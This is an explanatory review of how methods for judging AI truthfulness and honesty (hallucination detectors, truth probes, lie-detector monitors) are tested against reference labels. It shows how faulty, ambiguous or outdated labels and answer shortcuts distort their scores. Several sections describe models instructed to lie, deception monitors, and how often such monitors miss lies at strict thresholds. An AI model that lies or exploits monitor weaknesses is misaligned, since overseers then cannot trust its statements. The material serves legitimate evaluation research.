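# When the Reference Labels Are Wrong: Testing AI Truthfulness Methods Against Faulty Ground Truth

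## What are truthfulness methods tested against?

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes text piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation of what came before. Its false statements read as fluently as its true ones. Researchers have built various methods to judge whether a model's statements are true, or whether the model is being honest.

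To test one of these methods, an experimenter needs a set of statements, each paired with the right verdict. That recorded verdict is the *reference label* (also called "ground truth" or "gold label"), and the person, program or model that assigns it is the *labeler*. A method scores well when its verdicts match the labels. How well the score reflects the method's actual performance depends on whether the labels are right and record the property the method's builders had in mind.

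### Four kinds of method

A *factuality evaluation* scores a whole model by how many questions on a fixed list it answers correctly. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA, which has 4,326 short questions, each with a reference answer. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the list to 1,000 questions, in part because some of the reference answers were wrong. In both versions, a *judge*, here a second language model, compares each response with the reference answer and grades it correct, incorrect or not attempted.

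*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception, for instance about what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false. A model that always replied "No comment" would therefore get a perfect score for truthfulness, so answers are also scored for informativeness.

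A *hallucination detector* scores how suspect a single answer is. "Hallucination" is the usual word for fluent text with fabricated or incorrect content. The detector takes in a question and a model's answer, usually with some further evidence. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) review detectors that use different kinds of evidence. Some have the model answer the same question many times and measure how far the answers diverge, since a model that gives five different birthplaces for one painter is probably guessing. Others use the model's internal state. None of these detectors is given the reference answer, which the experimenter keeps back for labeling.

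A *truth probe* also uses the model's internal state. It is a small classifier that takes in the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes a sentence, and outputs "true" or "false". Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, filled in templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", once truly and once falsely for each city, and recorded the activations at the end of each sentence. Their simplest probe subtracts the average of the activations for false statements, μ⁻, from the average for true ones, μ⁺. The difference, θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, is a direction pointing from false to true. A new statement with activations x gets the score θ·x, and a high score means "true". In the larger models they tested, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four") classified statements about Spanish vocabulary with more than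 95% accuracy.

An *honesty monitor*, also called a deception monitor or lie detector, judges from a model's response or conduct whether the model is asserting something it believes to be false. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) compared four. The first was a judge model that read the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. The second asked the model yes-or-no follow-up questions and measured the probabilities of the two answers. The other two were probes on the model's activations, one of them trained on conversations that included a question like "Did you lie?".

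We call any method that judges a model's statements or conduct a *monitor*. This includes the judge inside a factuality evaluation, which also needs checking. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) checked the judge for the image questions in their suite of evaluations by having people mark contradictions sentence by sentence and comparing the judge's verdicts with those marks.

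### How a validation runs

Take a hallucination detector. The experimenter goes through four steps.

1. Collect statements: have a model answer a few hundred questions from a public trivia set that comes with reference answers.
2. Label them: a person or a program compares each answer with the reference answer and records "hallucinated" or "not hallucinated".
3. Run the detector on the same answers, without showing it the labels.
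4. Count how often verdict and label match.

Labeling statements for truth probes takes almost no work, since the template and a list of cities determine the labels. The experimenter still has to hold some statements back for testing, because a probe's accuracy on its training examples overstates how good it is. Marks and Tegmark trained on a random 80% of a dataset and tested on the other 20%, or on a different dataset.

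The first step is hard when testing honesty monitors, because the experimenter needs examples of lies. Cooney and colleagues asked models trivia questions under some instructions that encouraged lying and others that encouraged honesty. They kept only the questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, and took those correct answers as evidence of what it believed.

### Accuracy, errors and AUROC

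Suppose a detector has judged 200 answers, 80 of which carry the label "hallucinated". (The numbers are invented.)

| | Label: hallucinated | Label: not hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor flags the answer | 60 true positives | 12 false positives |
| Monitor passes the answer | 20 false negatives | 108 true negatives |

"Positive" refers to whatever the monitor is looking for, here a hallucination. *Accuracy* is the share of all verdicts that match the labels, (60 + 108) / 200 or 84%. A *false positive* is a false alarm, and the false-positive rate is the share of answers without hallucinations that the monitor flags, 12 / 120 or 10%. A *false negative* is a miss, and the false-negative rate is the share of hallucinations that the monitor fails to flag, 20 / 80 or 25%. Accuracy alone can mislead badly when positives are rare. If only 2 of the 200 answers were hallucinations, a monitor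 that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate.

Most monitors output a score, and the experimenter chooses the threshold above which a score counts as a flag. A lower threshold catches more positive cases but raises more false alarms. *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a single threshold. It is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. If three hallucinated answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two sound ones score 0.5 and 0.2, there are six pairs of a hallucinated and a sound answer. Only the pair 0.4 and 0.5 is in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

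*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a study of which kinds of lie are detectable in a model's activations, uses AUROC as its main measure because it needs no threshold. The study also acknowledges that a lie detector in real use needs a strict limit on false positives, since they penalize honest behavior. Under such a limit, a monitor with an almost perfect AUROC can still miss most cases. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of deception by models that operate software tools, a probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification. At 1%, it caught 18.9%.

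All of these figures are calculated as if the labels were correct. The experimenter uses the labels to assign each answer to a column of the table and to determine which cases count as positive when forming the pairs.

### What a label can record

A label of "false" may mean that an answer is factually wrong, that a reference text does not support it, or (in a test of honesty) that the model does not believe it. These meanings can lead to different labels for the same answer to a question about a head of government. The British government's website gives Keir Starmer's term as Prime Minister, on the page *The Rt Hon Sir Keir Starmer KCB KC MP*, as 5 July 2024 to 20 July 2026. Andy Burnham took office the day Starmer's term ended, according to *The Rt Hon Andy Burnham MP* (2026).

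In a hypothetical test in December 2026, an experimenter asks two models, "Who is the Prime Minister of the United Kingdom?" The reference answer, "Keir Starmer", was written in 2025 and has not been revised. The older model was trained on text that stops in 2025, while the newer one is given a search result about Burnham's appointment. Each model answers twice, once when asked plainly and once when instructed to name the other man.

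| Model and answer | The world | The 2025 reference | The model's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, asked plainly: "Keir Starmer" | false | supported | honest |
| Older, under instruction: "Andy Burnham" | true | contradicted | dishonest |
| Newer, asked plainly: "Andy Burnham" | true | contradicted | honest |
| Newer, under instruction: "Keir Starmer" | false | supported | dishonest |

The reference is out of date, so its label is the opposite of the truth in every row. Neither the label nor the truth gives any information about the last column.

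Lin and colleagues intend their labels to reflect literal truth about the real world, so a claim that holds only within a tradition, such as astrology, counts as false. Someone still has to decide what is literally true. Marks and Tegmark wanted uncontroversial statements and took their cities from a public database. They label "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" as TRUE. Most governments regard the city as part of Ukraine, but Russia has controlled it since 2014.

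*The reference text.* Valjakka and colleagues distinguish *reference faithfulness* from *factual correctness*. An answer fails on faithfulness if it contains any claim that the reference does not support. It fails on factual correctness if it contains a claim that contradicts the reference, or a specific claim (a date, a name, a number) that is untrue. The two criteria can therefore disagree about true claims that the reference omits. For example, if the question is who was Prime Minister on 1 January 2026 and the reference answer is "Keir Starmer", a model might reply "Keir Starmer, a former Director of Public Prosecutions". The addition is true but not in the reference, so the answer counts as a hallucination under the faithfulness criterion but not under the factual one. Faithfulness is often the right criterion when the task is to summarize a document, as Valjakka and colleagues point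 out, but it is the wrong one when the experimenter wants to know whether answers are true.

Their factual criterion also depends partly on the reference, because an answer that contradicts the reference fails. A labeler who applied the definition literally to the stale question would therefore mark "Andy Burnham" as a hallucination. One precaution is to ask only questions whose answers do not change over time. *HalluLens* (2025) lists this among the criteria for SimpleQA, along with a single answer and supporting evidence. The criterion would rule out "Who is the Prime Minister?" unless the question specified a date, as in "Who was Prime Minister on 1 January 2026?"

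*The model's belief.* Whether a language model believes anything in the human sense is disputed, so researchers use working definitions. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing pressures it to deceive. They ask each question three times in neutral terms, add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no, and record "no belief" if the replies conflict. Honesty is whether the model's statement (S) matches its belief (B). The model's accuracy, as distinct from a monitor's, is whether B matches the truth (T). The older model's plain "Keir Starmer" is inaccurate but honest.

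The definitions allow for the second row of the table, a true statement that is nonetheless dishonest. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) train monitors to detect "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false, and note that these can be objectively true. They accept several kinds of evidence for a belief. The model's context may plainly state the fact, as the newer model's search result does. The model may state the fact once the experimenter removes the pressure from the prompt. Or the model may have done well in training that required learning the fact.

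All of this is inferred from the model's inputs, outputs and history, and the inference can be wrong. Cooney and colleagues observe that a model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It might have come to believe the claim, or learned the reply as a reflex. They surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained for experiments of this sort, and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

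### When monitor and label disagree

The table of 200 answers contains 32 mismatches between the monitor and the labels, 12 false positives and 20 false negatives. All 32 are usually counted as the monitor's errors, but only because the experimenter trusts the labeler. Accuracy measures how often the two match, so it is the same whichever one is taken as correct. If the experimenter had scored the labels against the monitor's verdicts instead, the labels would have been 84% accurate, with 12 misses and 20 false alarms.

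Suppose a hallucination detector flags the older model's answer, "Keir Starmer", in December 2026. The detector is right, but the stale reference supports the answer, so the label is "not hallucinated" and the experimenter records a false positive. If the detector had missed the error, the experimenter would have scored it as correct.

A corrected label can still disagree with a monitor that works properly. Suppose the experimenter updates the reference to "Andy Burnham" and tests an honesty monitor on the same answer. The monitor passes the answer because the model said what it believed. The label is now "false", so the experimenter records a miss, even though both the monitor's verdict and the label are correct. A mismatch can therefore come from a bad monitor, a bad label, or two correct verdicts on different questions. All three are counted as the same kind of miss, and the experimenter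 needs evidence from outside the comparison to tell them apart.

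## How often are the labels wrong, ambiguous or out of date?

Published audits found that about 3% of labels were faulty in SimpleQA and more than 20% in one test of dialogue systems. These figures are hard to compare because auditors use different methods and disagree about what counts as a fault. A faulty label may have been wrong from the start, become wrong later, or give only one of two defensible answers.

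### Kinds of fault

A label that is simply wrong is the easiest kind to fix. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, quote an item from SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, in which someone has 14 bags of cookies, with 28 cookies and 86 candies in total. The question is how many bags of cookies there are. The reference answer is 2, the number of cookies in each bag, and an experimenter only has to change it to 14.

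Changing the label does not help if the question has more than one right answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* mentions a SimpleQA question about the year John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was shown at the Pacific National Exhibition. The car was there in both 2014 and 2015, so a model can give a true answer and still be marked wrong. Other questions ask for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying. A question can also contradict itself. One problem in GSM8K, a set of school math exercises, refers to ten stalls of cows at the start and twenty at the end.

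Good sources also disagree on some claims. History.com and Wikipedia give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve. His service records could perhaps settle the date. The disagreement over which country Sevastopol is in can't be settled with records, because it is about whose claim to recognize.

A correct label can also become wrong within a few years. SelfAware, a question set from 2023, gives China as the most populous country in the world, but the answer is now India.

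Finally, a label can copy a mistake from its source. FEVEROUS is a fact-checking dataset whose labelers used Wikipedia to decide whether each claim was supported or refuted. One claim concerns François de Bourbon-Montpensier, who was born in 1492 and received the duchy of Châtellerault in 1515. Another Wikipedia page dates the title 23 years too early. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) points out that the label therefore depends on which page the labeler opens. Errors also pass from one benchmark to the next. According to *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), reasoning errors in GSM8K and faulty answer keys in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, reappear in later benchmarks, sometimes across many generated variants of one question.

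### Audits of whole datasets

*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) audited four datasets from TRUE, a collection of tests for reference faithfulness. Each item pairs a source text with a generated text, and the label records whether the generated text is consistent with the source.

They drew 160 test items from each dataset and had four language models relabel them, each under four prompts. They averaged the probabilities to get one verdict per item. Where that verdict differed from the original label, two of the authors judged the item without seeing either answer, then discussed their disagreements.

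| Dataset | Task | Models disagree with label | Label wrong, per the experts | Wrong labels among the disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | Summarization | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| BEGIN | Dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| VitaminC | Fact verification | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| PAWS | Paraphrase | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

The last column follows from the two before it. Across all four datasets, the label was wrong in slightly under half of the disagreements between labels and models, and the models were wrong in the rest. When the models were more than 95% confident in the opposite verdict, the label was wrong over two-thirds of the time. In one such case, the source text described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016 and the generated text was "She is the nominee in 2016", but the original label was "inconsistent".

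Many of the disputed items were unclear even to people who knew the guidelines. The two experts initially agreed on only 75.7% of the items they judged, and on 93.2% after discussion. Nahum and colleagues also paid crowd workers to label 400 of the items, with three workers per item. The workers' agreement was 0.07 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Labels from untrained, unsupervised workers would have been nearly useless here, although the study deliberately recruited low-cost workers.

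Correcting the labels changed the ranking of the nine models tested. GPT-4's AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.93, which moved it from third place to first. DeBERTa-v3, a much smaller model trained on other items from the same four datasets, fell from 0.84 to 0.80 and from second place to eighth. Its training labels contained the same kinds of mistake, so part of its original score presumably came from reproducing them.

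The measured gain for GPT-4 is probably too large. GPT-4 was one of the four models whose disagreement with a label sent the item to the experts. When those models agreed with a wrong label, nobody checked it, and correcting it would have lowered GPT-4's score. GPT-4o was not used to choose the items, and its score still rose from 0.81 to 0.91, but it is closely related to GPT-4 and may well make the same mistakes.

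Developers tend to retire older benchmarks on which the best models score 90–95%, assuming that the remaining errors come from faulty labels. Vendrow and colleagues tested this assumption by giving questions from fifteen benchmarks to several leading models and inspecting by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong labels on sound questions and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. They call the results "platinum" benchmarks, meaning that a score of 100% should be attainable.

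| Benchmark | Questions | Removed | Relabeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| SingleOp, SingleEq and MultiArith (simple arithmetic) | 442 | 21 | 3 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) | 300 | 27 | 3 |
| GSM8K (school math) | 300 | 26 | 1 |
| MMLU (high school math) | 270 | 2 | 0 |
| Three logic tests from BIG-bench | 600 | 9 | 0 |
| TabFact (reading tables) | 200 | 27 | 3 |
| SQuAD2.0, HotpotQA and DROP (reading comprehension) | 750 | 193 | 16 |
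| Winograd WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 5 | 0 |
| VQA v2.0 (questions about photographs) | 600 | 352 | all, in a new format |

Excluding the photographs, they removed 310 questions and relabeled only 26. Most of the problems were in the questions, and few were plain labeling mistakes. Reading comprehension did badly because many questions were too open-ended for anyone to list every acceptable answer. SQuAD2.0 also contains deliberately unanswerable questions, some of which make no sense. For example, a worker wrote "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" by replacing "is" with "isn't" in a question.

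On most of the fifteen benchmarks, more than half of the models' apparent failures were on faulty questions. On GSM8K, SVAMP, TabFact and VQA v2.0, the share of faulty questions was larger than the error rate that developers of leading models reported. For GSM8K, that share is 9% by the table's counts but 5% in the paper's introduction. These figures are minimums, because faulty questions were not inspected if every model gave the reference answer.

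Bad labels did not explain all of the models' errors. On most of the cleaned benchmarks, no model scored 100%. One Winograd question describes someone who stirred coffee with a pen, which was a bad idea "because it got full of ink", and asks what "it" refers to. Most models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, failed to answer "the coffee". Errors like this one were easy to dismiss while the benchmark still contained bad labels.

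### SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam

SimpleQA's labels came from a more careful process than most. A paid trainer wrote each question and its answer, with a link to a supporting page, and a second trainer answered the question without seeing the first answer. OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers matched and the trainers' sources came from at least two different websites.

To estimate how many errors remained, OpenAI had a third trainer answer 1,000 of the finished questions. An automatic grader marked 56 of the answers wrong, and the researchers read all of them. They found that 15 were grader mistakes and 13 were trainer mistakes, either incomplete answers or misread sources. The other 28 were due to real problems with the question or the reference answer, which gives an estimated error rate of about 3%. This estimate assumes that the grader passed no wrong answers. It also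 misses any error that all three trainers shared, which is a real possibility because Wikipedia is a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions.

A label error rate of 3% mattered little when the best models answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. By early 2026, GPT-5-thinking with web search had reached 95.1% accuracy, according to *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026). If the 3% estimate is right, faulty labels could explain more than half of its remaining errors.

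Haas and colleagues found a higher rate when they cleaned SimpleQA. They removed near-duplicates and balanced the topics, which left 1,218 questions, and then checked the reference answers against the cited pages and the results of models with web search. They dropped 101 questions as ambiguous or because the sources pointed to different answers, and another 44 because the sources gave numbers more than 5% away from the reference, for a total of 12%. They also replaced single numbers with acceptable ranges, so a model can now give the longitude of Lilongwe as anything from 33.7586 to 33.8022 instead of exactly 33.7738. These three steps raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 54.0 to 58.4, on a scale that combines how many questions a model gets right with how often it is right when it tries. More than half of that gain came from the ranges and the dropped numeric questions.

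Part of the gap between 3% and 12% comes from a stricter standard, and part probably comes from how people choose hard questions. OpenAI's trainers could keep a question only if at least one of four model responses was wrong. Haas and colleagues, when choosing among similar questions, preferred those that three leading models all failed. A question with a wrong reference answer easily passes such a filter, because correct responses to it are marked wrong.

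In a hypothetical set of 1,000 proposed questions, 20 have a wrong reference answer, and models correctly answer 80% of the other 980. A filter that discards every question where the models' answer matches the reference removes 784 of the sound questions and almost none of the faulty ones. That leaves 196 sound questions and about 20 faulty ones, so the share of wrong labels rises from 2% to about 9%.

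Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions, combined a filter of this kind with light checking. The organizers discarded any exact-match question that a model got right. They asked reviewers to check whether the answer made sense, but excused them if they lacked the background or if solving the problem would take more than five minutes (*Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025), which is a broad exemption for questions at the edge of a specialist's knowledge. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected version of the exam, cites a July 2025 estimate by FutureHouse, a research organization that builds AI for science, that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers are likely wrong. The corrected version keeps a separate set of questions whose answers are still in dispute.

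### Contradictions inside Wikipedia

Many benchmarks take their answers from Wikipedia, so its error rate limits how accurate their labels can be. No one can check all of Wikipedia against outside evidence, but researchers can search it for pages that contradict each other. When two pages disagree about the same thing, at least one usually needs correcting.

Semnani and colleagues drew 700 single facts at random from the English Wikipedia of 1 November 2024. For each fact, a language model searched the rest of the encyclopedia for contradictions. It flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed 23 of the contradictions, or 3.3% of the sample (±1.7 percentage points). The true rate is probably higher, since the model can miss some contradictions.

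The same method found these contradictions in benchmarks. Other parts of Wikipedia contradict 4.0% of the answers in AmbigQA, a question set whose makers wanted each question to have only one answer. They also contradict 7.3% of the claims labeled "supports" in FEVEROUS, so a labeler who had landed on a different page could have chosen "refutes". In a larger collection of confirmed contradictions, a little over half were about numbers, and 42% of those were off by one, often in a date. A monitor that checks facts against Wikipedia could make the same off-by-one error as the label and be marked correct.

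Wikipedia's editors tag some of the contradictions they notice, and *WikiContradict* (2024) is a benchmark built from those tags. Only 130 of the 261 tags examined were valid. The benchmark has 253 questions based on the valid tags, each with two contradictory passages and two reference answers. This is a reasonable way to keep a disputed fact in a test without treating it as settled.

### TruthfulQA

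Hundreds of studies have used TruthfulQA, some to train truth probes as well as to score models. Lin and colleagues wrote all the questions themselves. They tested a first batch on the largest GPT-3 model and kept the 437 it did not consistently get right. They wrote the other 380 without testing them on the model.

TruthfulQA takes its true reference answers from Wikipedia or another listed source and adds common variations. For "Where is Walt Disney's body?", the true answers include that it was cremated, that it is in Forest Lawn Memorial Park, and that it is in Glendale, California. The false answers also draw on web searches for misconceptions and conspiracy theories, which produced the claims that Disney is frozen or lies beneath a theme park ride.

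Deciding whether a model's own answer was true took more judgment. Each answer was given one of 13 descriptions, each with a fixed score between 0 and 1, and counted as true if it scored at least 0.5. "The mirror will shatter into a million pieces" is "mostly true" and gets 0.9. The answer that a black cat will run away if you cross its path is "sometimes true" and gets 0.2, so it counts as false. These choices are sensible, but another careful person could have chosen differently.

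The benchmark's human score of 94% comes from one person, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access and a suggested two minutes for each. Lin and colleagues marked 6% of these answers false. A second person saw 100 questions, each with one true and one false reference answer, and disagreed with the authors' choice on 7. The authors suspect that both people made some mistakes for lack of time. The 6% therefore mixes human errors with label errors, and nobody has separated them. A model that scores above 94% may be more accurate than the first participant, or its answers may match the authors' labels more closely.

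In an online discussion in early 2025, a critic called TruthfulQA "actually quite bad" and claimed that many of its questions had bad labels. One of its authors replied that the critic had pointed to only one question, and agreed that its label was debatable. The author accepted that the benchmark contained mistakes but said "this is true of almost all benchmarks of this kind". The critic conceded the point about evidence, then counted the sources and found that about 60% of the questions cite Wikipedia. The critic argued that Wikipedia is fine for a question about what happens when you cut an earthworm in half, but that a benchmark should leave out contested politics and questions whose answers change.

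The evidence favors the author on whether "many" labels are wrong. The only direct measurements, two small checks in the original paper, suggest an error rate of at most 6 or 7% at the time. The critic's worry about changing answers is better supported. Alex Turner examined 256 of the questions and found 19 that needed a date but lacked one, such as whether more than 20% of Americans have passports. He thought the answers to about 15 of those could plausibly change.

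#### Answering without the question

In the multiple-choice version, a model picks the one true answer from a list. Turner's main finding was that two test-taking tricks work on this version without any knowledge of the subject, or even of the question.

The first trick is to rule out any answer that implies another answer on the list, since only one can be correct. If the options for a song's meaning include both "smoking weed" and "smoking marijuana", neither can be right. The second is to pick the odd one out. If five options describe drowning, falling in or falling in love, and the sixth is that nothing happens, the sixth is the odd one out.

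A simple decision tree applies whichever trick leaves fewer options and guesses among those, without seeing the question. It should get 79.6% of the 256 questions right, based on hand-made notes on which options each trick would eliminate, compared with 22.4% for random guessing. The 79.6% figure is theoretical and may be slightly too high because of an error in the notes. When Turner had a language model eliminate the options, also without seeing the question, the tree got 66.6% right.

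The weakness came from reusing the answers in a multiple-choice test. The dataset included many paraphrases of each false answer so that a grader could recognize it in a model's free response. Those paraphrases are harmless in grading, but they give the answer away on a multiple-choice list. The original scoring method calculated the model's probability for each answer separately, without showing it the other options. Other researchers later began to show models the whole list.

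The TruthfulQA team responded in 2025 with a version that offers one true and one false answer, which they had tried to match in format and length. They argued that the old results were probably valid, because nearly all models did better with two options than with the full list, and a model that exploited the extra options should have done worse without them. But guessing alone gets 50% with two options and only about 22% with the full list, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. The team still recommended the new version.

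The new version has shortcuts too. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model on half of the answer pairs, without the questions, and it chose the true answer in 83% of the remaining pairs. The model may have used some knowledge of the world, so this result does not prove that the wording alone gives the answer away.

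Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, ruled that out with a classifier whose only inputs were six numbers for each answer, including its length, its count of negations and its rate of hedging words. The classifier sorted true from false answers with 68.9% accuracy, mostly by counting negations, because true answers to questions about misconceptions often begin with "No". The authors acknowledge that this pattern is natural given the subject, but a benchmark for truthfulness in general should not reward it. They released a subset of 476 pairs, chosen so that the same classifier does little better than chance.

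HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, is much worse. Its hallucinated answers to questions average 11.2 words, while its correct answers average 2.3, and the six-number classifier reaches an AUROC of 0.973. HaluBench, a later benchmark, includes 10,000 HaluEval items among its 14,900 test items, with their labels unchanged.

The shortcut can work even if all of these labels are correct, because they coincide with something besides truth. A hallucination detector that only flagged long answers would score very well on HaluEval, and correcting every factual error in the labels would not reveal the flaw.

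### Answers that have gone out of date

In *When Benchmarks Age* (2025), Jiang, Chang and colleagues measured how out of date five popular question sets had become. They had a language model pick out the time-sensitive questions, whose factual answers can change. For each one, they compared the reference answer *y*, the current answer *y\** that a program found on the web in July 2025, and the tested model's answer *ŷ*. They defined three measures using only the time-sensitive questions.

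- The *Dataset Drift Score* is the share of questions for which *y* ≠ *y\**. It measures how many references are out of date.
- The *Evaluation Misleading Rate* is the share for which *ŷ* = *y\** but *ŷ* ≠ *y*. In these cases the model is up to date and loses the mark.
- The *Temporal Alignment Gap* is the share for which *ŷ* = *y\** minus the share for which *ŷ* = *y*. It is positive if the model agrees with the current facts more often than with the benchmark.

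For the question about the most populous country, the label *y* is China, but the correct answer *y\** is India. A model that answers "China" is scored as correct, while one that answers "India" adds to the misleading rate and widens the gap.

| Benchmark | Time-sensitive | Of these, outdated | Outdated share of the whole set | Misleading rate, Llama-2-7B | Misleading rate, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
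| TriviaQA (2017) | 2.2% | 37.1% | 0.8% | 14.7% | 19.9% |
| BoolQ (2019) | 13.8% | 63.8% | 8.8% | 9.1% | 17.1% |
| Natural Questions (2019) | 10.2% | 24.2% | 2.5% | 10.3% | 24.1% |
| TruthfulQA (2022) | 19.6% | 36.9% | 7.2% | 11.3% | 23.1% |
| SelfAware (2023) | 11.2% | 28.3% | 3.2% | 15.2% | 22.1% |

Outdated labels penalized GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) more than Llama-2 (July 2023) on every benchmark. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4o-mini lost 4.5% of all questions to outdated labels and Llama-2 lost 2.2%. Newer models are not always penalized more, however. Llama-3.2-3B, released in September 2024, had a lower misleading rate than Llama-2 on all five benchmarks, probably because it is a small model that has learned fewer current facts that outdated labels would mark wrong.

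Outdated labels can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose the answers to 10 of a benchmark's 100 questions have changed since it was published. One model was trained before the changes and the other after, and each gives the answer that was correct when its training ended on 80% of both the changed and unchanged questions. The older model matches the benchmark's labels on 80 questions. The newer one matches them on 72, and its 8 correct answers to the changed questions are marked wrong. Scored against current facts, the older model would get 72 and the newer one 80.

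One reviewer of the paper doubted that the problem was large, pointing out that the outdated share of the whole set, as in the fourth column, was below 3.2% for three of the five. Others accepted that the problem was real but objected that the paper relied mostly on language models, with limited human checking, and offered no remedy. Jiang and colleagues replied that they had meant to diagnose the problem, and that the damage is confined to the time-sensitive questions, where models regularly lose marks for correct answers. Both sides are correct, but about different quantities. The reviewer's figure is the relevant one for a model's overall score, and it is negligible for TriviaQA.

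The objection about human checking deserves more weight than the paper gave it. When people reviewed 105 of the retrieved answers, they found about 10% of them inaccurate. A wrong "current" answer will usually differ from the reference label, which makes the label look outdated.

The 63.8% for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, is probably much too high, because the figures behind it cannot all be right. The reference and the current answer supposedly differ on 287 of its 450 time-sensitive questions, which leaves 163 on which they agree. Yet GPT-4o-mini matched the current answer on 350 questions and failed to match the reference on only 77 of those, so it must have matched both on 273, which is impossible if the two agree on only 163. A language model classified each pair of answers as stating the same fact or not, and its classifications were evidently inconsistent.

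BoolQ supplies a passage of text with each question. Outdated passages moved Qwen2.5-7B towards outdated answers, which the benchmark counted as correct. Without the passages, the model agreed with the current facts 2.7 percentage points more often than with the references. With them, it agreed with the references 12.2 points more often.

To illustrate an outdated passage, Jiang and colleagues gave the reviewers a question about whether you have to pay to use the ITV Hub, a British streaming service. The reference answer is yes, although viewers can now watch free with adverts. But the quoted passage describes ITV Hub+, a paid service that let subscribers watch without them. This suggests the ordinary service was always free and the label was wrong from the beginning.

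## What goes wrong when a program or a model assigns the labels?

A reference answer can be correct and up to date and still lead to a wrong label. In most tests of hallucination detectors, the reference is a few words long and the model's answer is a sentence or a paragraph. Grading thousands of answers by hand is slow and expensive, so experimenters usually have a program or another model decide whether each answer matches its reference.

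### Three ways to compare an answer with a reference

The simplest method counts shared words. ROUGE-L, a measure designed for scoring summaries, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference, with gaps allowed. Precision (P) is the length of that sequence divided by the number of words in the answer, and recall (R) is its length divided by the number of words in the reference. The usual score is F1 = 2PR / (P + R), and an answer that scores below some threshold counts as a hallucination. Valjakka and colleagues list four earlier detector papers that labeled answers this way, with thresholds of 0.3 or 0.5.

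*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak et al., 2025) gives examples of how scoring by word overlap fails. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replied that Jane Austen wrote it and that it came out in 1813. The reply has twelve words and shares one with the reference, "1813", so P = 1/12, R = 1 and F1 = 0.15, and the correct answer is labelled a hallucination at either threshold. Another model answered "23 episodes" where the reference was "24 episodes". Half of the words match, so F1 = 0.5 and the wrong answer passes at 0.3. When the reference is one word, a correct answer of *n* words scores at most 2/(*n* + 1), so any answer longer than five words fails at 0.3.

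An *entailment model* is a classifier trained to decide whether one text follows from another. The experimenter gives it the reference as the premise and the tested model's answer as the conclusion, and labels the answer a hallucination if the classifier assigns entailment a low probability.

The third option, a judge, is common in recent detector papers. *DRIFT* (2026) uses GPT-4o to compare each answer with the reference, on the grounds that string matching is unreliable. *CHORD* (2026) also prefers a judge because overlap scores produce noisy labels. Experimenters who use a judge still have to decide how to label replies such as "I don't know". *CHORD* groups them with the correct answers, while Janiak and colleagues count them as hallucinations. In one of their experiments, Llama-3.1-8B declined to answer 692 of 3,610 questions, so this choice alone would change 19% of the labels.

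### Supported or true

These methods also differ in what they count as a hallucination. Valjakka and colleagues state the two criteria, reference faithfulness and factual correctness, as formulas. In these formulas, *R* is the set of reference answers and *c* is any claim in the model's answer. *R* ⊨ *c* means that the reference gives sufficient evidence for the claim, and *R* ⊨ ¬*c* means that the reference contradicts it. A label of 1 means "hallucinated".

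- Reference faithfulness: y_faith = 1 if the answer contains some *c* for which *R* ⊨ *c* does not hold.
- Factual correctness: y_fact = 1 if the answer contains some *c* for which *R* ⊨ ¬*c*, or some specific, checkable *c* that is false.

One question in their study asks which city the River Yarra flows through, and the reference answer is "Melbourne". A model answered "Melbourne" and added that it is the capital of the Australian state of Victoria. The table compares that answer with three invented ones.

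| Answer | Faithfulness label | Factual label |
|---|---|---|
| Melbourne | sound | sound |
| Melbourne, the capital of Victoria | hallucinated | sound |
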